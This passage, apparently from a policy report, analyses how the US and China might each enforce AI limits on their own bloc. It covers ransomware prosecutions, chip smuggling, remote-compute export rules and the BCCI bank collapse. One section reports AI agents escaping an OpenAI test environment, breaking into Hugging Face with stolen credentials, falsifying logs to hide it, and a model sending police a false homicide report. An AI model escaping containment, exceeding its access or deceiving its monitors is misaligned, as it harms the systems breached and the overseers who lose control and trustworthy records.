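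| Expected harm at home (h) | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 6 | Penalty of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cannot deter | Above 0.83 | Above 0.42 |
| 2 | Cannot deter | Above 0.50 | Above 0.25 |
| 4 | Above 0.33 | Above 0.17 | Above 0.08 |
| 6 | No detection needed | No detection needed | No detection needed |

The bottom row describes a government that expects most of the harm to fall on itself. If 6 of the 10 units of harm would fall at home, it loses by tolerating the project even if nobody finds out. Its rival then has little to monitor except whether that government is competent. If all the harm would fall abroad, the rival needs either a very good chance of detection or a very large penalty to deter the government from tolerating the project.

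Detection here requires the other power to find the project and conclude that the enforcement failure was deliberate. Otherwise, it won't impose the full penalty. If it has an 80 percent chance of finding the project but only a 50 percent chance of rejecting a claim of incapacity, q is 0.40, which is too low to deter light policing in the original example. A cheating government can therefore gain a lot from making that claim plausible.

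### Russia and the ransomware gangs

Ransomware gangs break into computers, lock the files and demand payment to unlock them. In 2021 the United States asked Russia to police gangs on Russian soil, much as one leading power would ask the other to police its own bloc under divided enforcement. American agents couldn't make arrests in Russia, and most of the victims were elsewhere.

The request followed some expensive attacks. In May 2021 one gang forced Colonial Pipeline to temporarily close a pipeline that supplies roughly half the fuel used on the American East Coast (Miller and Tucker, 2021, *Biden tells Putin Russia must crack down on cybercriminals*). Colonial paid about $4.4 million, and the meat company JBS paid another group of hackers $11 million. Presidents Biden and Putin met in June and set up a group of experts to discuss the problem. Soon afterwards, an attack linked to the REvil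 gang hit victims in at least 17 countries.

On July 9 Biden called Putin, asked him to disrupt the gangs, and said the United States would take "any necessary action" to defend itself, according to the American Presidency Project's *Readout of President Joseph R. Biden, Jr. Call with President Vladimir Putin*. Miller and Tucker report that Biden expected Russia to act even against gangs it didn't sponsor, if Washington gave it enough information to identify them. The Kremlin countered that American agencies had made no requests in the past month.

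#### The arrests and the trials

On January 14, 2022, Russia's security service, the FSB, detained 14 suspected members of REvil. In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022), an American official said that Washington had shared information about individual hackers through the experts' group, and that one of the men arrested was responsible for the pipeline attack. The official expected Russia to prosecute the men under its own law. A reporter on the call pointed out that the two countries had no extradition treaty and that Russia seldom prosecuted such people.

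The FSB seized 426 million rubles, $600,000, 500,000 euros and 20 expensive cars. But the charges concerned the illegal circulation of means of payment, the trade publication MSSP Alert reported at the time, and didn't mention extortion. REvil had also stopped operating in 2021, before the arrests.

Russia invaded Ukraine in February, and the experts' group stopped meeting. Oleg Khramov, the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, blamed Washington for ending its part in the group in March, according to TASS's *US not cooperating with Russia’s Security Council on cybersecurity since 2022*. By late May, prosecutors had only enough evidence to accuse the suspects of shopping with card details stolen from two Mexicans living in the United States. A defense lawyer suggested that Russia release the men to help its security services fight Ukrainian hackers, as CyberScoop reported in *REvil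 prosecutions reach a ‘dead end,’ Russian media reports* (2022).

The men stayed in custody, however. In October 2024 a court sentenced four of them to between four and a half and six years, according to CyberScoop. Four more received five-year terms in June 2025 but were released immediately because they had already spent long enough in detention. The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) notes that only eight of the 14 had been brought to court, and that the case against the last four was unrelated to the ransomware attacks.

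#### Excuse or incapacity

Russian officials said they lacked American evidence. Oleg Shakirov, a Moscow expert on cyber policy, told CyberScoop that this might look like an excuse, but that police would naturally need help from foreign victims or investigators when a gang had attacked nobody in Russia. He has a point, because a prosecutor in St. Petersburg can't easily prove what happened to a computer in Florida.

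Other cases favor the less charitable explanation. In September 2024 American and European authorities seized the infrastructure of Cryptex and UAPS, two services that laundered money for criminals. About a week later Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests, but they took no visible action against several leaders of Trickbot, a larger hacking group, whom European police had publicly named. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* argues that Moscow gives up people of little use to it and protects those who supply intelligence. Recorded Future sells security services, and its report relies partly on leaked chats, which it treats as indications rather than proof. The report also describes the REvil sentences as suspended, although the men had served their time. Still, so many arrests in about a week are hard to explain if Russia is generally unable to police cybercrime.

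The model would predict much of this. Experts told RFE/RL that the Kremlin had long ignored gangs that spared Russian companies and citizens. In the model, that means h was close to zero. Some hackers were also useful to the intelligence services. After the invasion, Washington imposed severe sanctions for other reasons, which left it with less to threaten over ransomware.

Some of this happened even when relations between the United States and Russia were better. The FBI and Russian police had been cooperating since a 1994 agreement, but Russian interest declined, and the Americans began asking about hackers who worked with Russian intelligence. Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity expert, describes both problems in Zero Day's *When Russia Helped the U.S. Nab Cybercriminals*. In an AI agreement, the equivalent would be a request to shut down a developer that works for the other side's military.

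The case also suggests that if one power sends a notice without its evidence, the other has an excuse for finding nothing. The work on each side was also less separate than it seemed, because the prosecutions depended on a channel that closed because of an unrelated war. In December 2025, Khramov said that cooperation could resume under a 1999 legal assistance treaty if Washington wanted it (Interfax, 2025).

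### How the United States polices its own developers

Neither the United States nor China has promised the other that it will limit AI projects, so neither can yet be accused of enforcing such limits lightly. How each treats its own developers gives some idea of how it might behave.

The largest test so far of how the United States polices its own AI companies began in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its software. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Anthropic's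 incidents included a false homicide report that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

#### The federal response

On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous behavior, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have a board committee review the results (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing", but Baker Botts found no formal way to enforce it. The same day, the vice president welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies over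 regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

The accord now has some deadlines. After a meeting on December 3, the White House said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They "will aim" to hold the board committees' first meetings by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These steps could produce records that a government would need if it had to report to Beijing. But each company hires its own auditor, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

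The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has been more forceful. On September 30 it disclosed an industry-wide investigation, which Reuters described as the first official American law enforcement action over rogue AI agents. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information, each more than 50 pages long, and on October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae reported that Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, warned investors that the investigation might force it to redesign its models. By early November the FTC had taken no formal action against either company.

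A federal task force has also ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic have been late in some cases, according to Ars Technica, as cited by Infobae. Such delays would matter a great deal under divided enforcement, because the US government can't tell China about an incident it doesn't know about, and China may mistake that ignorance for dishonesty.

Honest disagreement can be hard to identify. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman and a vice chair of the task force, told Reuters in September that logs from the incidents showed AI systems following instructions, not acting on their own. But California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI built models that disobey instructions and deceive the people monitoring them. Ferguson may sincerely think that existing consumer law can deal with a badly instructed tool, but his view also suits an administration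 that opposes new regulation. If a Chinese agent broke into an American company, Beijing could judge his sincerity by whether he described that incident the same way.

#### The states

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. He accuses it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, and calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations, CyberScoop reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was being singled out for a problem every major AI lab had identified and would continue to work constructively with his office.

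Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, but the court could count far more. The greater threat is probably Bonta's request that a judge order the company to change its practices and give up the profits from them (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If the expected penalty is smaller than what a company gains by breaking the rules, a fine is just a cost of business. A government deciding whether to overlook the violation faces a similar choice.

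At least eight other states have sued OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT does to children and other users. Two days after Bonta filed his suit, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said she had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over apparent intrusions into banks by uncontrolled agents, according to 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*. Mayes hasn't named the other companies, and the investigation may not lead to charges.

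State legislatures have written their own rules. A California law signed in 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws (Werbach 2025, *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*). When that failed, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some of those laws in court.

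On this record, a president who wanted to go easy on American developers would have trouble doing it quietly. State attorneys general are elected separately in most states, and they can demand documents that end up in court files and newspapers, where Beijing could learn a lot from them. But attorneys general act for people in their own states, and they usually need a victim or a broken state law. A secret training run above MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations might involve neither. The decision to act would then fall to the federal government, whose president has said the country won't be "putting on brakes".

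### How China polices its own developers

China has more binding rules than the United States, but they deal mainly with services. Werbach notes that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, supervises assessments of chatbots. The 2023 measures on generative AI exempt companies and institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so a developer could train a very powerful model in private without being subject to the measures. Beijing would need new rules to enforce a limit on training.

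Chinese regulators often enforce rules in campaigns, with long quiet periods in between. In April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration began a campaign against the misuse of AI, and by June it said it had dealt with more than 3,500 products. Campaigns can do a lot quickly, but they suit content and apps better than training runs, which may start and finish between campaigns. They also let officials choose their targets, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether a regulator was busy or was avoiding a favored company.

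#### Local protection

In China, much of the daily enforcement would fall to local officials, whose careers depend partly on growth and investment. During the central government's campaign against air pollution, which began in 2013, local governments in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions, interfered with monitoring equipment and delayed enforcement to protect their factories. Compliance improved after Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities.

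AI companies could receive similar protection. The speech-recognition company iFlytek is a source of pride in Anhui province, and Guizhou, one of China's poorer provinces, has built much of its development plan around data centers. If officials in Guizhou hid a covered project from Beijing, they would be deceiving their own central government, but Washington would see only that China had broken its promise. Washington's best evidence of Beijing's good faith would be how Beijing responded after learning of the project. Sending a central inspection team, as it did over pollution, would suggest good faith.

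Beijing can discipline powerful companies when it wants to. In November 2020 regulators halted the huge share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. The following April they fined its affiliate Alibaba, now a leading AI developer, about $2.8 billion. A government with that record would struggle to persuade Washington that it could not close a known data center. It could more credibly claim that it had failed to find a hidden one. A developer might split a prohibited run into parts that each stayed below the limit, and an inspector who relied on the company's paperwork could honestly miss it.

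Light policing is easier to conceal in China than in the United States because China has no independent prosecutors. No provincial official could sue a company against the wishes of the Communist Party leadership, and regulators often settle problems in private meetings with executives. But if the leadership decided to be strict, no court would be likely to stop it. Washington would therefore be relying on the intentions of a few people, with few public records to help judge them.

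#### Open-weight models

Beijing's support for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, could become another source of conflict. DeepSeek has committed to publishing its models, and Werbach writes that Alibaba and Baidu moved toward publishing their best models, "no doubt with the encouragement of the Chinese state". If the list of covered projects included publishing the weights of very capable models, Chinese officials would have to stop something they had been promoting. Chinese developers gain users and influence abroad by publishing, while much of the harm from misuse could fall on other countries.

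Reluctance to restrict open models might be sincere, however. Beijing supported them before there was any agreement to evade, and the American government supports them too. If both governments were lenient about publication, each could see what the other was doing, but neither would have much reason to impose a penalty. In the model's terms, q would be close to 1 but S close to zero. The two sides therefore have good reason to settle the status of open models before signing anything, since otherwise both might leave the same part of the agreement unenforced.

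China's growing independence in chips would also weaken the main American penalty, and with it China's incentive to police its own side strictly. In the original example, if the penalty falls from 6 to 3, even certain detection no longer deters light policing. An agreement that China has good reason to keep in 2027 may therefore be much less secure five years later, even if Chinese leaders' views on AI stay the same.

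### Fear of uncontrolled AI at home

Governments also have their own reasons to be strict. An AI system that escapes its developer's control may do its first damage in the country where it was built. Werbach compares this to accidental nuclear war, which the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to prevent despite their other disagreements.

Recent American behavior gives this argument some support. Most of the enforcement described above followed incidents that affected American companies, public agencies or consumers. According to Reuters reporting in 24 Chasa, large American banks have limited outside agents' access to customers' accounts. In the model's terms, h rose once officials saw that the harm could occur at home, and enforcement rose with it. China's leaders have at least as much reason to worry, because they regard uncontrolled information as a threat to the Party's rule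 and have spent decades building the means to suppress it.

But a government may be strict about some dangers and lenient about others. Werbach adds that many dangerous uses of advanced AI, such as finding unknown software flaws or recruiting spies, have military or intelligence value, and that neither country is likely to give them up. A model that is very good at breaking into foreign computers mostly benefits the government that controls it, as long as the model stays under control. Officials who trust the developer's safeguards will put h low and b high. The same government might quickly shut down an agent that attacked American banks but protect the project that trained it.

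Even a government that fears a catastrophe at home may tolerate a dangerous project if it thinks a rival is likely to cause the same catastrophe. Suppose Washington puts an American project's expected harm at home at 6 and its benefit at 5. That alone would justify closing the project. But if Washington also thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a similar Chinese project will cause the same catastrophe anyway, closing the American project prevents only 30 percent of the harm, or 1.8. Washington will then tolerate the project unless the chance of detection exceeds about 0.53.

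Suspicion can make light policing spread. If Washington believes that China is sparing its own developers, it has less reason to restrain American ones, and Beijing may draw the same conclusion from what it sees in the United States. Conversely, if Washington became confident enough in Chinese enforcement to lower its 70 percent estimate to 10 percent, closing its own project would prevent 5.4 units of harm, and Washington would again have reason to close it even if nobody was watching.

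## Chips, clouds and models that cross from one bloc to the other

A government that wants to protect a project can police it lightly, or it can sometimes claim that the project belongs to the other bloc. That claim would be absurd for an American company training a model on its own chips in Texas, but it is much more plausible for a project with ties to both blocs or to neither. Such projects would be common, because chips, rented computing and published models already cross between the blocs in large quantities.

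### A data center with several possible enforcers

A hypothetical data center in Malaysia holds 5,000 H100 chips, which Nvidia designed in California and TSMC made in Taiwan. A Singapore company, in which Chinese investors hold 40 percent, owns the building and the chips. A developer based in Hangzhou rents the whole site and begins a prohibited training run. At the speed assumed earlier, the run passes MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about six days.

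| What the rule looks at | In this example | Power responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the building | Malaysia | Neither, unless Malaysia is in a sphere |
| Headquarters of the building's owner | Singapore | Neither, unless Singapore is in a sphere |
| Investors behind the owner | Chinese, with 40 percent | China, if a minority stake counts |
| Headquarters of the developer | China | China |
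| Design of the chips | United States | United States |
| Manufacture of the chips | Taiwan | Probably the United States, though Beijing would object |

If location decides, Malaysian police could cut the electricity within minutes, but neither power may have promised the other that they will.

If ownership decides which bloc enforces, the rule has to specify which owner counts. The developer is probably the best choice, since it decides what to train, and Beijing could stop the run quickly by ordering managers in Hangzhou to end it. But some companies with Chinese founders have moved their headquarters to Singapore. Beijing asserted its authority over Chinese founders when it blocked Meta's purchase, but it might be less eager to claim a company that it would then have to shut down.

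If responsibility depends on where the chips come from, it falls to the United States. Even this rule can produce two answers, because a chip contains materials from many countries. In October 2025 China announced controls on foreign-made goods containing small amounts of its rare earths, then suspended them within a month. If both countries had insisted on their claims, each could have treated the same chip as its own.

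Each rule also leads to a different way to stop the project. China can stop the developer, the United States can refuse to sell the owner more chips, and Malaysia can shut down the building. If only the developer stops, the owner can rent the same chips to somebody else the next day.

### Overlap and vacancy

*Overlap* occurs when both powers claim a project, and *vacancy* when neither does. Overlap is often safer. Suppose each power would stop 70 percent of the projects it was responsible for. If both were responsible and their failures were unrelated, they would stop 91 percent. But each might make less effort because the other was also responsible. If that reduced each power's rate to 45 percent, together they would stop about 70 percent, no better than one power alone.

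Overlap can also cause a confrontation. In the Malaysian example, Beijing might order the developer to stop training and bring the half-trained model back to China, while Washington might order the data center's owner to preserve the servers and hand over the records. The owner might be unable to satisfy both orders. Each government could reasonably suspect that the other wanted the model for itself, and the dispute could outlast the training run.

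A vacancy, where neither government enforces the rules, is harder to notice. Beijing might argue that the developer is now a Singapore company, and Washington might argue that it is really Chinese. Both could then report that they had dealt with every covered project in their spheres while the run in Malaysia continued. A government can exploit a vacancy just by reading the assignment rule narrowly, without having to hide anything, as it would if it policed lightly. Strict enforcement elsewhere would give developers more reason to look for combinations of owner and location that left them without an enforcer.

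### Chips that end up in China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so there is some evidence of how well a bloc can keep its chips in. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, has the best recent estimate. It gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, or about a third of China's total compute, with 90 percent confidence that the number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, so a newer chip can count as several.

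Indictments and investigative reporting document nearly 300,000 smuggled chips. Epoch AI's estimate is higher because much smuggling goes undetected, but nobody can observe how much. The documented chips equal about a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or made itself. Smuggled chips could therefore make up from a fifth to more than half of China's total compute.

In an earlier paper, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. These implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered this evidence patchy and probably unreliable. The two medians cover different periods and use different units, so they don't show that smuggling grew almost fivefold.

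Trade statistics also suggest a large flow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with smuggling, but countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

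#### The prosecutions

American prosecutors have brought several large cases, five of which involve 14 defendants in total, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The Justice Department announced the cases in Tampa and Houston in late 2025. In March 2026 it charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China, as The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports. He pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker in the same case, pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026.

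The case of Greg Lui, a California businessman whom federal agents arrested on October 1, 2026, is the closest to the Malaysian example. Prosecutors accuse him of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, when exporting such equipment to either country did not require a license. One purchase order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million in total, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). At that price, and with the usual eight chips in each server, $300 million would buy roughly 8,500 H100s. If connected in one place, those chips could pass MIRI's limit in less than four days. The real number of H100s may be quite different, since prosecutors also accuse Lui of exporting older chips.

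In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people, including employees of Nvidia and Super Micro, over 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers (*Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, China Economic Review, 2026, relaying a Financial Times story). They allege that 74 of the servers entered China (EconoTimes). Under divided enforcement, Washington would depend on such prosecutors, but Beijing might refuse to recognize their findings.

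These cases show that the United States can investigate its own side, but slowly. Most of the shipments had arrived long before anybody faced charges, and prosecution doesn't bring the chips back. In one of the five cases, a judge excluded key evidence.

#### The present rules

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued a rule that took effect three days later. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers with American headquarters or parent companies if the seller files monthly reports. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a license unless they involve only preapproved companies. If the rule had existed in 2023, Lui's alleged shipments through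 Malaysia would have needed a license from the start.

Chips can also cross legally. In January 2026 the administration began considering licenses for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, with a 25 percent charge and a cap of half the volume sold to American customers. The forum post *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites a CNAS estimate that the cap would permit about 900,000 H200-equivalents. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so the cap would allow in more computing power than the median estimate of everything smuggled through 2025. An AI agreement that covered only smuggling could therefore miss the larger flow of chips.

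### Computing that Chinese companies rent abroad

A Chinese developer doesn't need to import a chip to use it. Before November 2026, companies headquartered in China could rent American-designed chips in foreign data centers, including in Southeast Asia, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that a Shanghai company, INF Tech, was to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. No public estimate of the total number of rented chips seems as careful as those for smuggled chips, partly because trade statistics don't record rentals.

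According to BIS (2026), the new rule should keep companies from evading shipment restrictions by computing remotely in third countries. It applies to any data center in the world that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Anybody who knowingly supplies covered chips to such a data center needs a license. Owners can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among sites that work as a single system.

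The rule also covers chips already in place. If a foreign data center later starts providing the restricted access, its owner or operator must get authorization, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days from the effective date, or until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, but not systems that generate content, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

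American lawyers disagree with BIS about what the law was before the new rule. BIS maintains that an older control always covered data centers where a Chinese remote user accounted for more than half of the computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past deployments contestable. If BIS is right, some companies broke the law without realizing it. BIS is taking public comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, so parts of it may change.

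In the Malaysian example, the data center's owner would need a license because the Hangzhou developer rents all 5,000 chips. American authority comes from the origin of the chips, but the restriction depends on where the tenant is headquartered and applies to whoever owns or operates the data center. The Commerce Department also plans to monitor countries that tolerate evasion, and may restrict imports from them. The United States is using all three assignment rules at once, which makes vacancy less likely but almost guarantees overlap. China's foreign ministry has promised "necessary measures" in response, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions*.

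This is still very different from enforcing an AI agreement. BIS would judge the license by American security interests, and an American developer could do the same training on the same chips without a license. The thresholds don't match either, since a Chinese tenant with 750 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days without triggering the new control. Washington would have to base the rule on what the chips are used for before Beijing could accept it as anything other than a measure aimed at Chinese companies.

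Even then, someone would have to know who the customers were. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China is using computing power unless companies have to identify their customers. The November rule moves toward this by requiring exporters to obtain records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them, and to treat a refusal as a warning sign. That works while the data center's owner wants more American chips, but an owner that has enough chips has less reason to cooperate.

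### Models that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the assignment rules stop working. Copies exist in many countries, the developer no longer controls them, and a user may need only a few chips of any make to run one. The last chance to enforce a limit is therefore before publication, when the power in charge of the developer can still forbid the release.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI introduced o1, an American model of about the same ability. OpenAI kept o1's weights private, but DeepSeek published R1's, along with detailed information about how it had trained the model, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. Anyone could then build on R1 without repeating DeepSeek's work.

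Capabilities spread even when developers keep their weights secret. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) cites research suggesting that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer following two years later would need about an eighth as much. Unlike someone who downloads published weights, that developer would still have to carry out a training run, which an enforcer might detect.

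American law has no export control written for model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted exports of the weights of closed frontier models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed it. Even the Biden rule didn't apply to published weights. So if an agreement covered publication, Washington would need a new law to stop American developers from publishing weights, and Beijing would have to stop developers it now encourages.

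Selling access is easier to police because the model runs on the developer's own computers, and the developer can cut a user off. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, warns that Chinese companies are selling such access in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, where neither power has direct oversight. But if the developer's home power is responsible, it doesn't much matter where the customers are. The essay also argues that a rule made now would hold because only about two dozen organizations work at the frontier and training has no dense network of export routes of the kind that formed around ordinary trade. The smuggling estimates suggest that such a network already exists, at least for chips.

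### Who gains from a leak

A chip that leaks from the American bloc adds to China's compute, so Beijing has little reason to stop it, and American export controls do not oblige it to. Chinese customs officials recorded billions of dollars' worth of servers arriving from Malaysia and did not have to ask how they had got there. One exception came in 2025, when customs officers tightened their checks on Nvidia chips while Beijing was urging companies to buy domestic ones, but this served China's own industrial policy and could end when that policy changes.

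The same conflict can arise in the other direction. If a Chinese developer published a prohibited model, American companies could use it for free, so Washington might complain less than it would about a secret project. Each country would be asking the other to prevent leaks that benefit the country making the request.

An agreement could change this by counting leaked chips against the receiving bloc. That requires a limit on each bloc's total compute, like the shares in Plan A, and not only on individual training runs. Let d be the share of leaked chips that investigators find, and m the number of permitted chips that the receiving bloc loses for each one found. Each leaked chip then adds, on average, 1 − dm chips to the bloc's total. The bloc gains nothing if

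m ≥ 1/d.

If smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents and the public evidence accounts for 300,000, d is about 0.45 and China would have to give up about 2.2 permitted chips for each one found. If the true total is 1.6 million, the number rises to about 5.3. Near the bottom of the range, one for one would be enough. Beijing would probably reject any multiple based on American indictments and an American research group's estimate. It might accept an initial amnesty that let it declare the chips already in China without penalty and counted them toward its limit from then on. Washington would be rewarding past smuggling, but it would also learn where some of the chips were. One percent of the median estimate could exceed MIRI's limit in less than five days.

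### A bank that no supervisor saw whole

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) is a useful example of a business that fell under many authorities, none of which was responsible for all of it. Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded it in 1972 with backing from Abu Dhabi. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, and its two main banks were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, but its managers worked largely from London. It eventually operated in about 70 countries. Until 1987 two accounting firms divided the audit, so neither examined the whole group.

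Luxembourg was formally BCCI's home supervisor, but nearly all the bank's business was elsewhere, and Luxembourg law didn't treat the holding company as a bank. Supervisors from several countries began meeting as a group in the late 1980s, but none of them took charge of the whole bank. Meanwhile, BCCI was hiding enormous losses and laundering drug money. After auditors described widespread fraud to the Bank of England, regulators in several countries jointly closed BCCI's main operations on July 5, 1991.

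Dozens of authorities could claim jurisdiction over some part of BCCI, but in practice the bank went mostly unsupervised. Luxembourg had the title of home supervisor, but this hadn't helped because it had neither a full view of the group nor much power over it. Overlapping jurisdiction did have one benefit. Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, was able to start investigating BCCI in 1989 on the basis of a fairly small local connection, without waiting for Luxembourg.

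The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the leading economies, responded in 1992 with minimum standards for international banks. Under these standards, a capable home authority should supervise each banking group as a whole and have the right to collect information from the bank's foreign offices. A bank should get consent from both its home authority and the host country's before opening a foreign branch or subsidiary. If a host authority isn't satisfied on these points, it can impose restrictions or keep the bank out. That last standard gave the others some force, since a bank that wanted to do business in London or New York needed a supervisor that the British or Americans trusted.

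If prosecutors are right, Lui's scheme fits the BCCI pattern, with the evidence split among three countries. An American manufacturer had a purchase order, and a packing list gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination. According to the indictment, one of Lui's associates soon emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 servers had gone on to China, where customs officers may have recorded their arrival.

The comparison has a serious weakness. British and Luxembourg supervisors might have been slow or timid, but neither government hoped to gain a strategic advantage from BCCI's fraud. The United States and China could each hope to gain from an AI project that the other failed to stop. Rules borrowed from banking would therefore need to work even when the home authority would rather not find out about a violation.

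### Default rules for boundary cases

The Basel requirement of consent from two authorities is perhaps the easiest to copy. Before a large data center opened outside the United States and China, its owner would have to name one of the two countries as responsible for each major tenant, and that country would have to accept. Otherwise neither country would let its companies supply chips. The two governments would have to do little more together than exchange letters, and each could refuse a sale without the other's permission. But the requirement would not affect data centers that already had their chips, and both countries would have to turn down customers.

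For existing sites, the powers could agree on a *default enforcer*. China might be responsible for developers that Chinese citizens or companies control, wherever they are headquartered, and the United States for developers on its own side. If neither accepted a case within 72 hours, it would go to the power whose companies designed the chips. In the Malaysian example, this leaves about three days before the run passes the limit. The two powers would need only a shared list of rules and a few officials on each side who could answer messages at night.

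Like Luxembourg, a default enforcer might still have the title but not the power to act. Washington can withhold future chips from an owner in Malaysia, but it can't stop a run there within three days unless the owner or the Malaysian police cooperate. A second deadline would help, because if the default enforcer hadn't stopped the project by then, the other power could act against the developer or the owner without breaking the agreement. At first, most unclaimed cases would fall to the United States because it designs most of the leading chips. Beijing might see that as an American license to interfere across Asia.

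Another possibility is that *the stricter claim prevails*. If either power judged that a project with links to both was covered, the project would have to stop, and the other power couldn't authorize it. This would settle overlapping claims without a long argument over who is responsible, but it also invites abuse. Because most leading chips use American designs, Washington could claim a link to data centers almost everywhere, including inside China, and Beijing would get much less in return.

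The rule would be more acceptable if it applied only outside the two powers' own territory, only to fixed numerical limits, and only for 30 days at a time. A 30-day stop at the Malaysian site would cost about $7 million if chips rented for $2 an hour, and the power that demanded the stop could pay this if it turned out to be wrong. The powers would need a small joint panel to decide who was wrong. That requires more cooperation than a default enforcer does, but much less than a shared enforcement agency would.

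A shared register of chips would do the most to limit leaks and would bring back the most joint work between the blocs. In *Part III* of a series on built-in controls for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose an international registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centers, with national intelligence agencies looking for violations. They accept that small amounts of compute would escape but think the system could still govern the most powerful models. That is less reassuring if the compute limit is as low as MIRI's.

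The United States already collects part of what a register would need. Companies that use the exemption for American buyers in the five licensed countries must report each month the buyer, its ultimate parent, the destination, and the type and quantity of chips. If Washington gave Beijing these reports, however, it would reveal where American companies keep their computing power. Each side could instead enter a coded version of every chip's serial number in the register. The two could then spot a chip that turned up in the wrong sphere without seeing each other's full lists.

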